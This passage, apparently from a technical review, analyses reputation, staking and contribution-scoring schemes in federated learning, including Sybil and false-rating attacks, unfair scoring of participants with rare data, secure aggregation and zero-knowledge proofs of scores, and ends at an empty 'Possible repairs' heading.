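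An entry fee or deposit lets a scheme trust newcomers immediately. *A Trust and Reputation System for IoT Exploiting Distributed Ledger Technology* (2021) gives newcomers a reputation only if they first use up a resource, such as the computing power needed to solve a puzzle. But people differ in what they can afford. In an example from Friedman and Resnick, poor players care 100 times as much about a given sum as wealthy ones, and players stay for ten periods on average. Cheating once gains 1 unit, so the fee must be roughly 100 to deter a wealthy player. A poor player can expect to earn only 10 units in total and would stay away. A refundable deposit costs honest participants less in the end, but they still need the money up front, and someone has to decide when to confiscate it.

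Identity checks avoid both the slow start and the fee. In Kang and colleagues' scheme, task owners check applicants' identities before looking at their reputations. But newcomers give up privacy, which is often the reason for using federated learning, and people without suitable documents can't join at all. Friedman and Resnick proposed a partial remedy in which an intermediary checks that a person has not registered before, then signs a new pseudonym without seeing it. Nobody can connect the pseudonym to the person, and each person gets only one, though someone could still get more by borrowing other people's identities.

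### Many identities at once

A Sybil attacker can create several identities at once, without waiting for the reputation of one to fail. Suppose it joins 80 other participants under 20 names. If each name starts with a reputation of 1 and the server selects participants in proportion to reputation, the attacker immediately gets 20% of the places.

Starting newcomers at zero delays this attack but may not make it much more work. The attacker can train one model, submit slightly different versions of the update under all 20 names, and build 20 good reputations with little more work than building one. It can then sacrifice them one at a time. Requiring a deposit for each identity would raise the cost, since 20 deposits of 64 tokens would tie up 1,280 tokens.

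### Taking only easy tasks

A participant can also raise its reputation by choosing easy tasks. Suppose reputation is the share of tasks completed successfully, and two equally skilled participants each succeed at 95% of easy tasks and 60% of hard ones. The first takes only easy tasks and has a reputation of 0.95. The second takes equal numbers of both and has 0.775, so an entry threshold of 0.80 excludes it even though it did the harder work. The first can then use its record to enter a valuable task that it is less likely to do well.

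R2CFL, the system in *Robust Reputation-Driven Crowdsourced Federated Learning*, may make this strategy more attractive, because old reputation carries more weight as a participant completes more tasks. After a below-average task, the new reputation is

$$R \leftarrow \omega\xi R + (1-\omega\xi)L, \qquad \omega = \tanh\!\left(\frac{\lambda T}{2}\right)$$

where $L$ is the score for the latest task, $T$ is the number of completed tasks, and $\xi$ and $\lambda$ are settings. With $\xi=0.7$ and $\lambda=0.2$, a score of zero lowers a reputation of 0.9 to 0.12 after two tasks, but only to 0.61 after 20. The formula counts easy and hard tasks equally, so 20 easy ones provide good protection against the consequences of a later attack. Keeping a separate reputation for each kind of task would help, but an honest participant would then be a newcomer again whenever it tried something different.

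### False ratings

When participants rate one another, attackers can give rivals bad ratings (badmouthing) and allies good ones (ballot stuffing). Srivatsa and colleagues require both sides of a transaction to sign a record of it before either can submit a rating. This prevents an attacker from rating strangers, but two allies can still sign as many records as they like.

Their second defence gives a rating more weight if the rater has agreed with the reader in the past. If participants $n$ and $x$ have both rated the same $m$ others, and $A(n,r)$ is the average rating $n$ gave to $r$, their similarity is

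$$\text{Sim}(n,x)=1-\sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\sum_r \bigl(A(n,r)-A(x,r)\bigr)^2}$$

Suppose an honest participant rated three others 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2. A rater that gave them 0.9, 0.7 and 0.3 has a similarity of 0.92, while an attacker that gave them 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9 has a similarity of 0.36. In simulations, trusting raters according to this similarity worked better than trusting them according to their own reputations when there were many attackers or when attackers colluded. It is less effective against selective lies. An attacker that rates 19 participants honestly and understates the twentieth by 0.8 still has a similarity of 0.82. The method also can't judge a newcomer's ratings, because a newcomer has no shared history with anyone.

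False ratings become harder to filter when attackers keep changing names. *Safeguarding E-Commerce against Advisor Cheating Behaviors* (2013) tested an attack in which buyers gave one unfair rating and opened a new account the next day. The attack defeated a version of the beta reputation system that discards a buyer's ratings if the seller's overall reputation seems implausible given that buyer's experience. Suppose the overall reputation is 0.7. An honest buyer with 50 good purchases would expect about 0.98, with little uncertainty, so 0.7 looks implausible and the filter discards the buyer's ratings. An attacker with one bad rating would expect 0.33, but with so much uncertainty that 0.7 remains plausible and the filter keeps the rating. The other trust models in the study withstood this attack.

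### Ratings on a ledger

Von der Assen, Hunkeler and colleagues at the University of Zurich ran the most relevant test of false ratings in federated learning, described in *Reputation System based on Distributed Ledger to Secure Decentralized Federated Learning* (2024). In their system, participants exchange models directly and record their opinions of one another on a blockchain. Each participant calculates the cosine similarity between its own model and a neighbour's, then cubes it to exaggerate the differences, so a similarity of 0.9 becomes 0.73 and one of 0.5 becomes 0.13.

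A smart contract averages the opinions about each participant, counting only those from participants that exchanged models with it. It then penalises any average that lies far from the median:

$$R_j \leftarrow \frac{R_j}{4k_j^2}, \qquad k_j=\frac{|R_j-\text{median}|}{\sigma}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of all the reputations. The penalty applies if $\sigma$ is at least 5 and $k_j$ is at least 1. If nine participants have a reputation of 90 and one has 40, the standard deviation is 15, and the penalty cuts the outlier's reputation from 40 to 0.9. Even at the minimum $k_j$ of 1, where a participant is one standard deviation from the median, it loses three quarters of its reputation. The penalty also applies to unusually high reputations. Finally, participants average the models they received, using the reputations as weights.

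In the main test, ten participants trained on MNIST for ten rounds, and attackers added large random noise to their models. The ledger system's accuracy stayed high as the share of attackers rose. Krum was nearly as resilient but somewhat less accurate, and FedAvg's accuracy fell rapidly. The paper plots these accuracies but doesn't list them. The ledger system was also more accurate than both alternatives when there were no attackers, so at least part of its advantage didn't come from catching them.

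In a second test, attackers submitted random ratings starting in the fifth round. This disturbed everyone's reputation at first, but the system then reduced the attackers' reputations to zero and excluded their models. The published formula doesn't explain this result, because a participant's reputation depends on the ratings it receives, not those it gives. The attackers' models may also have been poor.

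Coordinated ratings are harder to defend against because they can prevent the penalty entirely. Suppose four of ten participants are attackers with bad models, and honest participants rate one another 90 and the attackers 20. The table compares three ways the attackers could rate participants. In the last, they give one another 100 and everyone else 0.

| Attackers' ratings | Honest reputation | Attackers' reputation before the penalty | Attackers' reputation after the penalty |
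|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 90 | 20 | 1.2 |
| Random, averaging 50 | 72 | 30 | 1.8 |
| Coordinated | 50 | 47 | 47 |

Random ratings leave a wide gap between attackers and honest participants, so the penalty still removes the attackers. Coordinated ratings bring the two groups so close together that the standard deviation falls to 1.6, below the minimum of 5. The attackers, though a minority, then keep almost as much weight per participant as the honest group.

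Von der Assen and colleagues concede that many attackers sending random ratings could make the system unusable, and they assume that fewer than half of the participants are malicious. They also found that attackers with noisy models rated one another highly because their models were similar, and that these ratings were higher than those among honest participants with non-IID data. Attackers can therefore support one another without agreeing to. One honest participant received middling ratings from both groups, and one attacker gained partial acceptance.

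The ledger also adds delay and expense. When the blockchain confirmed entries immediately, combining the models took 0.47 seconds, compared with 0.33 for Krum and 0.03 for FedAvg. With a new block every 12 seconds, as on Ethereum's main network, it took 9.08 seconds. At April 2024 prices on that network, a full run would have cost $13 with three participants and $79 with ten. Every participant can rate every other, so the cost grows roughly with the square of their number. Extrapolating from these two figures gives about $7,800 for 100 participants. A private blockchain would avoid these fees, but someone would have to run it and decide whom to admit.

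### Relying on direct experience

Participants can avoid false ratings altogether by trusting only what they have observed. Herath, Mahangade and Bagchi (2025), in *A Lightweight Reputation-Based Mechanism for Incentivizing Cooperation in Decentralized Federated Learning*, propose such a method for peer-to-peer learning. When several participants ask $i$ for its model, it ranks each of them, $j$, by

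$$S(i,j)=\bigl[\beta_T\,T(i,j)+\beta_R\,R(i,j)\bigr]\,Q(i,j)$$

$T$ is the share of $j$'s models that passed $i$'s Multi-Krum filter, $R$ is higher when $j$ has made fewer requests, and $Q$ is the share of $i$'s requests that $j$ answered. The weights $\beta_T$ and $\beta_R$ sum to one. Participants use a similar score to decide whom to ask for models.

The paper states that the method limits the influence of gradually malicious participants, but the experiments tested only selfish ones. In networks of 20 and 50 participants, honest participants could send five models per round, selfish ones sent between none and four, and everyone could request eight. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, honest participants received more models and reached higher accuracy on average, and selfish participants did better the more they shared. This is evidence that the method rewards sharing, but it doesn't show that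 the method stops poisoning.

The formula gives some reason for doubt because $T$ counts old and new models equally. A participant whose first 90 models passed still has a trust value of 0.9 after the next ten all fail.

A newcomer might never get a chance to share. All the values start at zero and $Q$ multiplies everything else, so a newcomer's score is zero until it has answered a request. In an established network, participants could fill all eight of their requests with peers that have positive scores. Reserving some requests for randomly chosen participants, as VARS-FL does when selecting who trains, would probably solve this. But it would also make it easier for a participant to abandon a bad reputation and rejoin as a newcomer.

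## When do these schemes punish honest participants?

An honest participant can lose reputation and tokens because its data are unusual, because the scoring involves chance, or because it trained in the same round as an attacker. *Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025) lists a damaged reputation, exclusion from later tasks and lost payments among the harms of being wrongly flagged, and warns that such mistakes can eventually discourage people from taking part.

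### The only participant with a class

Suppose ten participants train a model to recognise ten classes. Nine have similar data covering nine of the classes, and each sends the update (1, 0). The tenth has the only examples of the last class and sends (0, 1). With equal weights, the aggregate points along (9, 1), so the tenth's cosine score is 0.11. Krum gives its update the worst score, and the update has no effect on the median. The other nine can't vote in its favour either, because none of them has examples of the last class to test it on.

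Scores based on accuracy can do better. Suppose any one of the nine participants is enough to teach the model the common classes, and the tenth adds its own class to any group it joins. The table shows the resulting scores, including the Shapley value under less favourable conditions.

| Score | Each of the nine | The tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity to the aggregate | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| Krum, set for one attacker (lower is better) | 0 | 14 |
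| Leave-one-out, rare class is 10% of the test set | 0 | 10 |
| Shapley value, rare class is 10% of the test set | 10 | 10 |
| Shapley value, rare class is 1% of the test set | 11 | 1 |
| Shapley value, rare class is 10% but averaging hides it | 9.8 | 2 |

The tenth participant does well under the Shapley value only if the test set contains enough examples of its class and its update still has an effect after averaging. In the last row, the model learns the rare class only when the tenth participant is alone or with one other. In larger groups, averaging dilutes its update too much for the model to learn the class within one round. GTG-Shapley can disadvantage the tenth participant further by cutting joining orders short. When the rare class is 1% of the test set, a single common participant reaches 99 of the 100 points, so the method may stop before it measures what the tenth adds.

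### Tests with rare classes

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Is Shapley Value fair?*, studied "Mavericks", participants that hold all or most of the examples of a class. In their simulation, five of 50 participants trained in each round. When there was only one Maverick, its Shapley value was below average early in training and close to average later. With two or three Mavericks, their Shapley values were close to average.

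Huang and colleagues consider even an average score unfair to their Mavericks, because these participants held much more data than the others. That standard is debatable, since more data isn't always more useful. Their simulations are better evidence that Mavericks are undervalued than their proof, which seems to contain a sign error. They define a participant's influence as the loss with its update minus the loss without it, so a useful participant gets a lower number, but they then treat a low number as a low score.

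Yang, Jarin and colleagues (2024), in *Maverick-Aware Shapley Valuation for Client Selection in Federated Learning*, tested methods that choose participants by Shapley value. Two of their 50 participants were "Mavericks", each holding all the examples of one MNIST digit. A model that never learned those two digits could reach only about 80% accuracy. Random selection reached 73.8%, and two Shapley-based methods reached 74.0% and 73.9%. Yang and colleagues explain that the Mavericks' low scores reduced their chances of selection, so the model hardly benefited from their data.

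### Rare data or wrong labels?

*FedPCA* (2025) points out that participants with rare data and those with mislabelled data both have a higher loss than the rest. A server that gives high-loss participants less weight therefore wastes the rare data, but giving them more weight amplifies the wrong labels.

The same problem affects q-fair federated learning, which tries to improve the model for participants it serves poorly. Each participant multiplies its update by its loss raised to the power $q$. With $q=1$, a participant with a loss of 2.0 scales its update four times as much as one with a loss of 0.5, which can make it look like an attacker's enlarged update. *FUSE* (2026) uses a small trusted set of labelled examples to tell the two apart. In tests against seven attacks, it rejected between 0% and 9.7% of honest high-loss updates. Its accuracy under the worst attack was 3.9 to 30.1 percentage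 points higher than the best alternative's. A participant whose class is missing from the trusted set might not get the same protection.

### How the aggregation rule changes the scores

A participant's score can also depend on how the server combines updates. Pejo and colleagues compared FedAvg with Krum, Zeno, FedProx and FedNova. The last two are designed for participants that differ from one another. FedProx keeps each participant's model close to the shared one during training, and FedNova adjusts for different amounts of local work. The researchers ran each experiment ten times, with five participants training on CIFAR-10. They calculated GTG-Shapley scores and a cosine score averaged over the rounds, then scaled each set to add up to one.

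In one test, all five participants were honest but held different amounts and mixtures of data. The participant with 51% of the data had a cosine score of 0.556 under FedAvg, FedProx and FedNova. Its Shapley score was the lowest of the five under FedAvg (0.187) and the highest under FedProx (0.215). However, each score varied by about 0.03 between runs, and the differences between rules were not statistically significant.

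The clearest effect came from a test in which honest participants had similar images, but the share of labels that had been randomly reassigned differed from one participant to the next.

| Score and rule | 0% random labels | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine, FedAvg | 0.215 | 0.213 | 0.206 | 0.193 | 0.173 |
| Cosine, Zeno | 0.211 | 0.217 | 0.212 | 0.190 | 0.170 |
| Cosine, Krum | 0.188 | 0.190 | 0.192 | 0.219 | 0.212 |
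| Shapley, FedAvg | 0.203 | 0.193 | 0.197 | 0.218 | 0.189 |
| Shapley, Zeno | 0.187 | 0.227 | 0.198 | 0.201 | 0.187 |
| Shapley, Krum | 0.194 | 0.195 | 0.201 | 0.208 | 0.203 |

Under Krum, the participant with perfect labels got the lowest cosine score, and those with mostly random labels got the highest. Pejo and colleagues suspect that Krum struggled because nearly everyone's data were corrupted to some degree. They also tuned Krum for two attackers among five participants, although its guarantee covers only one attacker in a group that size. Since Krum returns a single participant's update, a bad choice affects everyone's cosine score.

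The Shapley scores hardly reflected label quality under any rule. If a server used the FedAvg scores to divide 10,000 tokens, the participant with perfect labels would earn 2,030 and the one with entirely random labels would earn 1,890. Scaling the scores may have compressed the differences, but a scheme that pays by share would have to scale them somehow.

### Chance in the scores

In the same experiments, the Shapley scores in the table varied by 0.025 to 0.057 between runs under FedAvg, even though nothing about the participants changed. That variation is equivalent to 250 to 570 tokens on an average payment of 2,000.

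Geimer, Fiz and State (2024), in *On the Volatility of Shapley-Based Contribution Metrics in Federated Learning*, ran more than 20,000 training runs with eight aggregation rules. Each run had three or five honest participants, who held different amounts of similar data. Switching rules could change one participant's share by up to 50% of the total reward. This figure compares different rules, so it doesn't measure the variation between identical runs.

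In their CIFAR-10 tests, three participants had nearly equal amounts of data, so each should have received about a third of the reward. Under FedAvg with two local passes over the data, the least accurate share was off by an average of six percentage points. Dividing the reward equally would have been more accurate than using Shapley scores under any of the eight rules.

Averaging scores over many runs can reduce their variation. *FedRandom* (Geimer, Fiz Pontiveros and State, 2026) picks one of five aggregation rules at random in each round, repeats the whole training process 30 times and averages the scores. The resulting scores varied at most a quarter as much as scores did across eight separate rules. Part of this improvement may come from leaving out Krum and other rules that gave unusual scores.

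The averages were not always much closer to the correct shares. The paper reports that the error fell by more than a third in half of all scenarios, but its table of average errors shows a fall that large in only three of 36 settings. Averaging can't correct a score that is consistently too low, and it would preserve the advantage of a free-rider that predicts the next update in every run. Thirty training runs are expensive, although a few large organisations might afford them.

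### Losing a stake over someone else's update

In Dong and colleagues' staking system, all five participants who trained in a round (the proposers) lose their stakes if voters reject the combined model. The rare-data clinic could cause this loss if its update lowers accuracy by more than 5% on most voters' data.

Suppose 20 of the 50 participants are malicious, and voters reject the model whenever at least three of the five proposers are malicious. An honest proposer loses its stake in 18% of the rounds in which it trains, and a malicious one in 51%. If two malicious proposers are enough for voters to reject the model, the figures rise to 54% and 87%.

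With a larger stake, an honest participant can survive fewer unlucky losses. Its 64 starting tokens cover eight losses at a stake of 8 but only two at a stake of 32. If two malicious proposers can spoil a round, an honest proposer has a 29% chance of losing both of its first two rounds. At a stake of 32, it would then have no tokens left and the system would remove it, whereas at a stake of 8 it would still have 48.

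This would explain why larger stakes removed honest proposers sooner in Dong and colleagues' experiments when there were many attackers. Although some honest participants lost everything, honest participants still held more tokens on average because successful proposers divide the stakes that others lose.

Testing each update separately would avoid penalising the whole group, but voters would have to run five tests instead of one. Attackers could also send updates that each look acceptable but cause damage when combined.

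### Early leaders

Selection by reputation can turn early luck into a lasting advantage. Suppose two participants do equally good work and start with one point each. In every round, the server picks one of them with a probability proportional to its points, and the chosen participant earns another point. After many rounds, one participant's share of the points is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. There is a 40% chance that one of them ends up with more than 80% of the points.

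A moving average limits this effect because reputation can't grow indefinitely, but payment rules can still magnify differences between participants. In *A Blockchain-based federated learning framework for secure aggregation and fair incentives* (2024), each participant's payment is its share of the round's contributions multiplied by its reputation. Reputation settles near the participant's average quality score, so small but honest participants with low scores are paid less through both their share and their reputation. A participant whose scores are twice as high eventually earns about four times as much.

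The framework rotates its committee to prevent a "reputation monopoly". The committee checks updates and usually earns more than the participants who train. Members can't serve twice in a row, and their reputation falls while they serve. In a test where participants had different amounts of data, the one with the most data joined the committee in the fifth round, lost reputation in the sixth and then repeated the cycle. Participants with more data still generally had higher reputations.

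Rotation also makes it easier for attackers to join the committee. In one setting, 12 of 30 participants serve on the committee, and the next 12 are chosen from the remaining 18. Only six of those are left out, so a poor reputation does little to keep an attacker off the committee. In the framework's own tests, a participant that attacked intermittently still joined the committee in round 11.

### Remedies and the openings they leave

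A grace period lets a participant fail occasionally without a penalty, as in Shrestha's system of strikes. Suppose a filter rejects an honest participant in 24% of rounds, as the filter in R2CFL did in one test, and the scheme takes a stake only after three rejections in a block of five rounds. The chance of a penalty in each block is 9%, but the chance of at least one penalty over 100 rounds is still 86%. An attacker whose good updates always pass could attack twice in every block without a penalty.

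Letting participants appeal for a second test could correct chance errors, but a new panel with the same kind of data would probably undervalue rare data again. The clinic could supply its own test cases, with some loss of patient privacy, but a free-rider could choose cases that make its update look useful. Appeals also take time and money. A fee would discourage frivolous appeals but also deter honest participants with few tokens.

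Scoring by class deals more directly with rare data. FedMS, the method of Yang and colleagues, calculates a separate Shapley value for each class and gives more weight to classes the model handles badly:

$$\phi_i = \sum_c \beta^c \phi_i^c, \qquad \beta^c = \frac{e^{(1-a_c)/T}}{\sum_k e^{(1-a_k)/T}}$$

Here $a_c$ is the accuracy on class $c$, and $T$ controls how much the weights differ. If accuracy is 90% on nine classes and 10% on the tenth, a $T$ of 0.5 gives the tenth class 35% of the total weight, however few test examples it has.

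In the test with two Mavericks, FedMS reached 82.9% on MNIST, while six other methods reached between 73.5% and 74.5%. On CIFAR-10, it reached 64.8%, compared with 62.7% for the best alternative. FedMS also aggregates only the group of updates that performs best across all classes, so the new scores may not explain the whole improvement. The server still needs test examples of every rare class. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could pose as Mavericks. Two participants might also collude, with one damaging a class to raise that class's weight and the other earning a large reward for repairing it.

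Exploration means reserving some training places for participants with low or unknown reputations. If one of five places is filled at random from 50 participants, each participant gets it once in 50 rounds on average. That may be too rare to rebuild a reputation in a short training run. Attackers can also get the random place, and one that controls 20 of 100 identities would get it a fifth of the time, whatever those identities' reputations.

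A server can instead favour participants with unusual data early in training, when the model has most to learn from them. Huang and colleagues' method, FedEMD, does this and then selects them less often, because including one in every round made the model worse in the long run. On MNIST, FedEMD took 40 rounds to reach 99% of the accuracy achieved by random selection, compared with 72 for random selection. On CIFAR-10, it took 107 rounds instead of 143. But FedEMD relies on participants to report honestly which classes they hold, so an attacker could get selected early by claiming to have a rare one.

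## What happens when scores are hidden for privacy or written to a blockchain?

An update can reveal information about the data behind it, so many federated learning systems hide each participant's update even from the server. This blocks most scoring methods, which need to examine updates one at a time. Blockchain schemes often publish scores so that anyone can check the payments, but a score can also reveal something about a participant's data.

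### How secure aggregation works

Secure aggregation lets a server learn the sum of the updates without seeing any individual update. The first practical version dates from 2017, and *DisAgg* (Mehmood, Tatsis and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Each pair of participants agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. One adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it, so the masks cancel when the server adds everything up.

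| Participant | Update | Masks | Value sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | +7, +2 | 14 |
| B | 3 | −7, +9 | 5 |
| C | 4 | −2, −9 | −7 |
| Total | 12 | 0 | 12 |

In practice the numbers wrap round at a large fixed limit, like hours on a clock, so each masked value looks random. If C drops out after agreeing on its masks, A's and B's masked values add up to 19 instead of 8. Participants therefore store pieces of their secrets with one another in advance, and those who remain help the server remove the leftover masks.

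In the 2017 protocol, every participant exchanges keys with every other, so the number of messages grows with the square of the number of participants. Mehmood and colleagues instead have a small committee of participants add up the updates. Each committee member receives only a fragment of each update and returns the sum of its fragments, and the server reconstructs the total from these sums. They estimate that with 100,000 participants, this is 4.6 times faster than the previous best method.

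Hiding the updates also hides attacks. If C sent 4,000 instead of 4, the server would see an odd total but not who caused it. *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo, 2025) requires each participant to prove that its hidden update is below a size limit, and the server leaves out updates that fail. An attacker can still send any harmful update within the limit, such as one trained on false labels.

### Finding poor updates from totals

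Krum, cosine scores and GTG-Shapley all need individual updates, but under secure aggregation the server can only use totals. Pejó, Tótth and Biczók (2020), in *Quality Inference in Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation*, ranked participants from these totals by using the fact that different participants train in each round. If a round improves the model more than the previous round did, everyone who trained in it gains a point and everyone who trained in the previous round loses one. If a round makes the model worse, everyone in it loses a point.

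An honest participant sometimes loses points because it trained alongside someone with poor data, but this should even out over many rounds. Pejó and colleagues tested the method on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with between 5 and 100 participants, whose data differed only in the share of random labels. After 100 rounds, the ranking was better than chance in all 12 settings, but it was less accurate with more participants.

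They call this leak "a bug, rather than a feature", since secure aggregation should stop anyone from learning whose data are poor. One remedy is to have everyone train in every round, but this also removes the scores.

Where the same organisations do train in every round, a server can divide them into overlapping groups and securely add up each group's updates, as an earlier scheme called FedGT does. Suppose five participants form the groups {1, 3, 4}, {2, 4, 5} and {1, 4, 5}. If there is one attacker, the pattern of damaged groups identifies it. Damage to the first group alone points to participant 3, and damage to all three points to participant 4. Two attackers can be mistaken for one, because participants 1 and 2 together also damage all three groups.

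Smaller groups weaken privacy. If the server also knew the total for all five participants, it could find participant 4's update by adding the first two groups' totals and subtracting the overall total. FedGT chooses its groups to prevent such calculations within a round. But Xhemrishi, Graell i Amat and Pejo (2025) warn in *Detect & Score* that privacy may weaken late in training, when each participant's model hardly changes between rounds and the server can compare groups across them.

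They combined these groups with Quality Inference's point system and tested the result on 15 participants over 20 rounds. The table gives F1 scores for identifying five attackers who shifted all their labels by one. The cosine method needs to see individual updates.

| Data | Quality Inference with groups | FedGT | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, similar data | 0.98 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
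| CIFAR-10, non-IID data | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Skin images, non-IID data | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.89 |

A method with less information did better than cosine similarity on non-IID data, which is encouraging. But the attackers were crude, and the 0.84 on non-IID CIFAR-10 had a standard deviation of 0.22 across runs.

*SLVR* (2025) keeps more of the usual tests by running them inside a secure multi-party computation, in which several computers calculate jointly on pieces of data that none of them can read alone. They compare each update's length with the median length and measure its effect on accuracy using other participants' validation data. The drawback is the computing resources this requires. Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning*, point out that even comparing two hidden numbers is relatively resource-intensive, and robust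 rules need many comparisons.

### Scores from participants' own reports

A participant knows the old model, the new model and its own update, so it can test the new model without its update and the old model with only its update added. Nobody else can check the results it reports. Jaramillo Velez, Biczok and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Leave-One-Out*, therefore calculate each participant's score from everyone else's reports, in a method called Everybody-Else:

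$$e_i = \frac{1}{2(n-1)^2}\sum_{j\neq i}\Bigl(\bigl[v(N)-v(\{j\})\bigr]+\bigl[v(N\setminus\{j\})-v(\varnothing)\bigr]\Bigr)$$

Each participant $j$ reports how much the others add to its own update and how much they achieve without it. Only participant $i$ is in every group that the others measure, so the sum of their reports should mostly reflect $i$'s contribution. The server then rescales the scores to add up to the model's total gain.

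In tests with nine participants on medical images and CIFAR-10, the resulting rankings correlated at 0.89 to 0.95 with those from a Shapley approximation that has access to every update. Leave-one-out rankings correlated at 0.55 to 0.82, and cosine similarity rankings at 0.21 or less.

The method is less suitable for dividing tokens. If A contributes nothing, B contributes 1 point and C contributes 2, their scores are 0.75, 1 and 1.25, so A receives a quarter of the pool. The scores become more equal as the group grows. With ten participants whose contributions add up, a free-rider would get 9.9% of the pool and a participant responsible for half the total gain would get 10.5%. Subtracting the lowest score from every score would restore the differences, but the lowest scorer would then always earn nothing, even if it was honest.

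To prevent manipulation, Jaramillo Velez and colleagues accept paying useless participants, but a participant can still gain by lying about the others. If C reports zero for both of its measurements, A's and B's scores fall, and the rescaling raises C's share from 42% to 50%. The study also assumes that participants don't collude or use false identities.

### What a published score can reveal

If a scheme gives extra weight to diseases the model handles badly and a clinic's score jumps one week, anyone who reads the ledger could guess that the clinic has treated a patient with a rare disease. *Challenges in Enabling Private Data Valuation* (Fu, Wang and Chandrasekaran, 2026) warns that distinctive scores can reveal that a particular record was in the training data or is unusual, and that repeated scoring reveals more over time.

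*Threshold KNN-Shapley* (2023) demonstrates an attack on Shapley values for a simple classifier that labels each example by its nearest neighbours. Each person's score depends on everyone else's data, so an attacker can use changes in the scores to infer whether a particular record is in the dataset.

The standard protection is differential privacy, which adds enough random noise that including or removing one record barely changes the output. Fu and colleagues point out that this conflicts with the purpose of a contribution score, which is to measure how much a record changes the result. Noise that hides a rare record is likely to hide its value too. They also note that a method that is safe for telling each owner its own score in private is generally not safe for publishing the full list.

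### Proving a score without showing it

A zero-knowledge proof would let a participant show that its score is high enough without publishing it. Suppose the server gives a participant a score of 73, and a smart contract pays anyone with at least 50. The participant publishes a cryptographic commitment to its score, which hides the number and prevents the participant from changing it later. The participant then publishes a proof that the hidden number is at least 50. Anyone can check the proof, but they learn nothing else about the number. A participant that committed to a score of 42 would have practically no chance of producing a valid proof.

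In *Security and Verifiability in Federated Learning* (Ghanta, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026), participants prove the accuracy of their models, and that accuracy determines their reputations. For LeNet, a small image network, a proof took 361 seconds to generate and 0.12 seconds to check. The paper presents the proof as evidence of genuine training, but the calculation it describes only runs the finished model on the participant's own validation data. A participant could choose easy validation examples, or train on the validation data, and still produce a valid proof.

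### Public scores against a hidden pass mark

*Tokenized Reward Systems for Federated Learning*, by Sendros, Pavlidis and colleagues, tests two smart contracts, one that publishes scores and one that hides them. The server scores each update from 0 to 100 by its cosine similarity to the average update, counting negative values as zero. The first contract pays in proportion to the scores. The second requires a zero-knowledge proof that a score is at least 50. Payments in proportion to hidden scores would reveal them, so with equal stakes the second contract pays the same to everyone who passes.

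Thirty participants with non-IID data trained a small network on MNIST for 20 rounds, with ten taking part in each round. Five were adversaries. Two sent updates of zero, two sent random noise, and one resubmitted updates from five rounds earlier. The table gives averages over three runs, except for the range. The Gini coefficient measures inequality, from 0 when everyone earns the same to 1 when one participant earns everything.

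| Result | Public scores | Hidden scores |
|---|---|---|
| Adversaries' share of tokens | 10.27% | 24.51% |
| Range across the three runs | 9.30–10.90% | 15.09–31.58% |
| Gini coefficient among honest participants | 0.22 | 0.46 |
| Rounds in which only adversaries were paid | 0 | 3.0 |
| Rounds in which nobody passed | 0 | 1.33 |

The adversaries made up 16.7% of participants. They earned less than that share of the tokens when scores were public and considerably more when scores were hidden. In the run that Sendros and colleagues describe in detail, the pass mark worked well at first. In each of the first five rounds, seven to nine honest participants passed and no adversaries did. By rounds 10 to 13, only one or two participants passed per round, and in round 14 nobody did. In the last four rounds, only adversaries passed, so they took all the tokens.

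### Why noise passes

The server compares each update with an average that includes it. Suppose the server averages $K$ updates, and one of them, $\delta_i$, is pure noise. Its product with the average $\bar\delta$ is

$$\delta_i\cdot\bar\delta = \frac{1}{K}\|\delta_i\|^2 + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j\neq i}\delta_i\cdot\delta_j$$

The network has about 44,000 parameters, and in that many dimensions random noise is almost at right angles to any other update. The second term is therefore close to zero. Dividing the first term by the lengths of the two vectors gives the cosine:

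$$\cos(\delta_i,\bar\delta) \approx \frac{\|\delta_i\|}{K\,\|\bar\delta\|}$$

A noise update's score therefore depends on its length relative to the average, even though its direction is random. In the experiment, the noise always had a length of about 2.1. As the model converged, the honest updates shrank, and so did the average. When the average's length fell to 0.42, the cosine was 2.1 / (10 × 0.42) = 0.5, which is the pass mark.

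| Round | Length of the average | Predicted cosine | Measured cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.73 | 0.121 | 0.117 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.310 | 0.303 |
| 10 | 0.43 | 0.491 | 0.496 |
| 12 | 0.42 | 0.506 | 0.513 |
| 15 | 0.35 | 0.594 | 0.596 |
| 18 | 0.31 | 0.682 | 0.681 |

The predictions are very close. Sendros and colleagues write that noise first passed in round 10, but in their measurements it was just below the threshold in that round and above it in round 12. If the honest updates shrank to nothing, a single noise update would make up the whole average and get a perfect score.

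An attacker wouldn't need to wait for this. By the same calculation, noise about five times as long would have passed in round 2, although it would also have damaged the model more.

The bias affects public scores too. In rounds 16 to 20 of the detailed run, noise averaged 48.8 points and honest updates 28.0, so a participant sending noise would have earned about 1.7 times as much as an honest one. The hidden pass mark made the problem worse because an honest participant with 49 points earned nothing, while a participant sending noise earned a full payment with 53.

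### False identities and the token pool

Hiding scores can also help a Sybil attacker while the scoring still works. Suppose an attacker has $s$ identities that each score $Q_s$, alongside $n$ honest participants that score $Q_h$ on average. If everyone passes and has the same stake, the attacker's share of the tokens is

$$\text{public: } \frac{s\,Q_s}{n\,Q_h+s\,Q_s} \qquad\qquad \text{hidden: } \frac{s}{n+s}$$

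The share is larger with hidden scores whenever honest participants score higher than the false identities. The table uses 20 honest participants with an average of 75 points and false identities that just reach 50. (Sendros and colleagues give slightly higher figures for public scores, which don't match their formula.)

| False identities | Share with public scores | Share with hidden scores |
|---|---|---|
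| 1 | 3.2% | 4.8% |
| 10 | 25.0% | 33.3% |
| 20 | 40.0% | 50.0% |

These figures assume a full stake for every identity. The hidden-score contract pays in proportion to stake, so an attacker that split one stake among ten identities would earn no more than with one. A scheme that paid every identity equally and required no stake would lack this protection.

### Possible repairs

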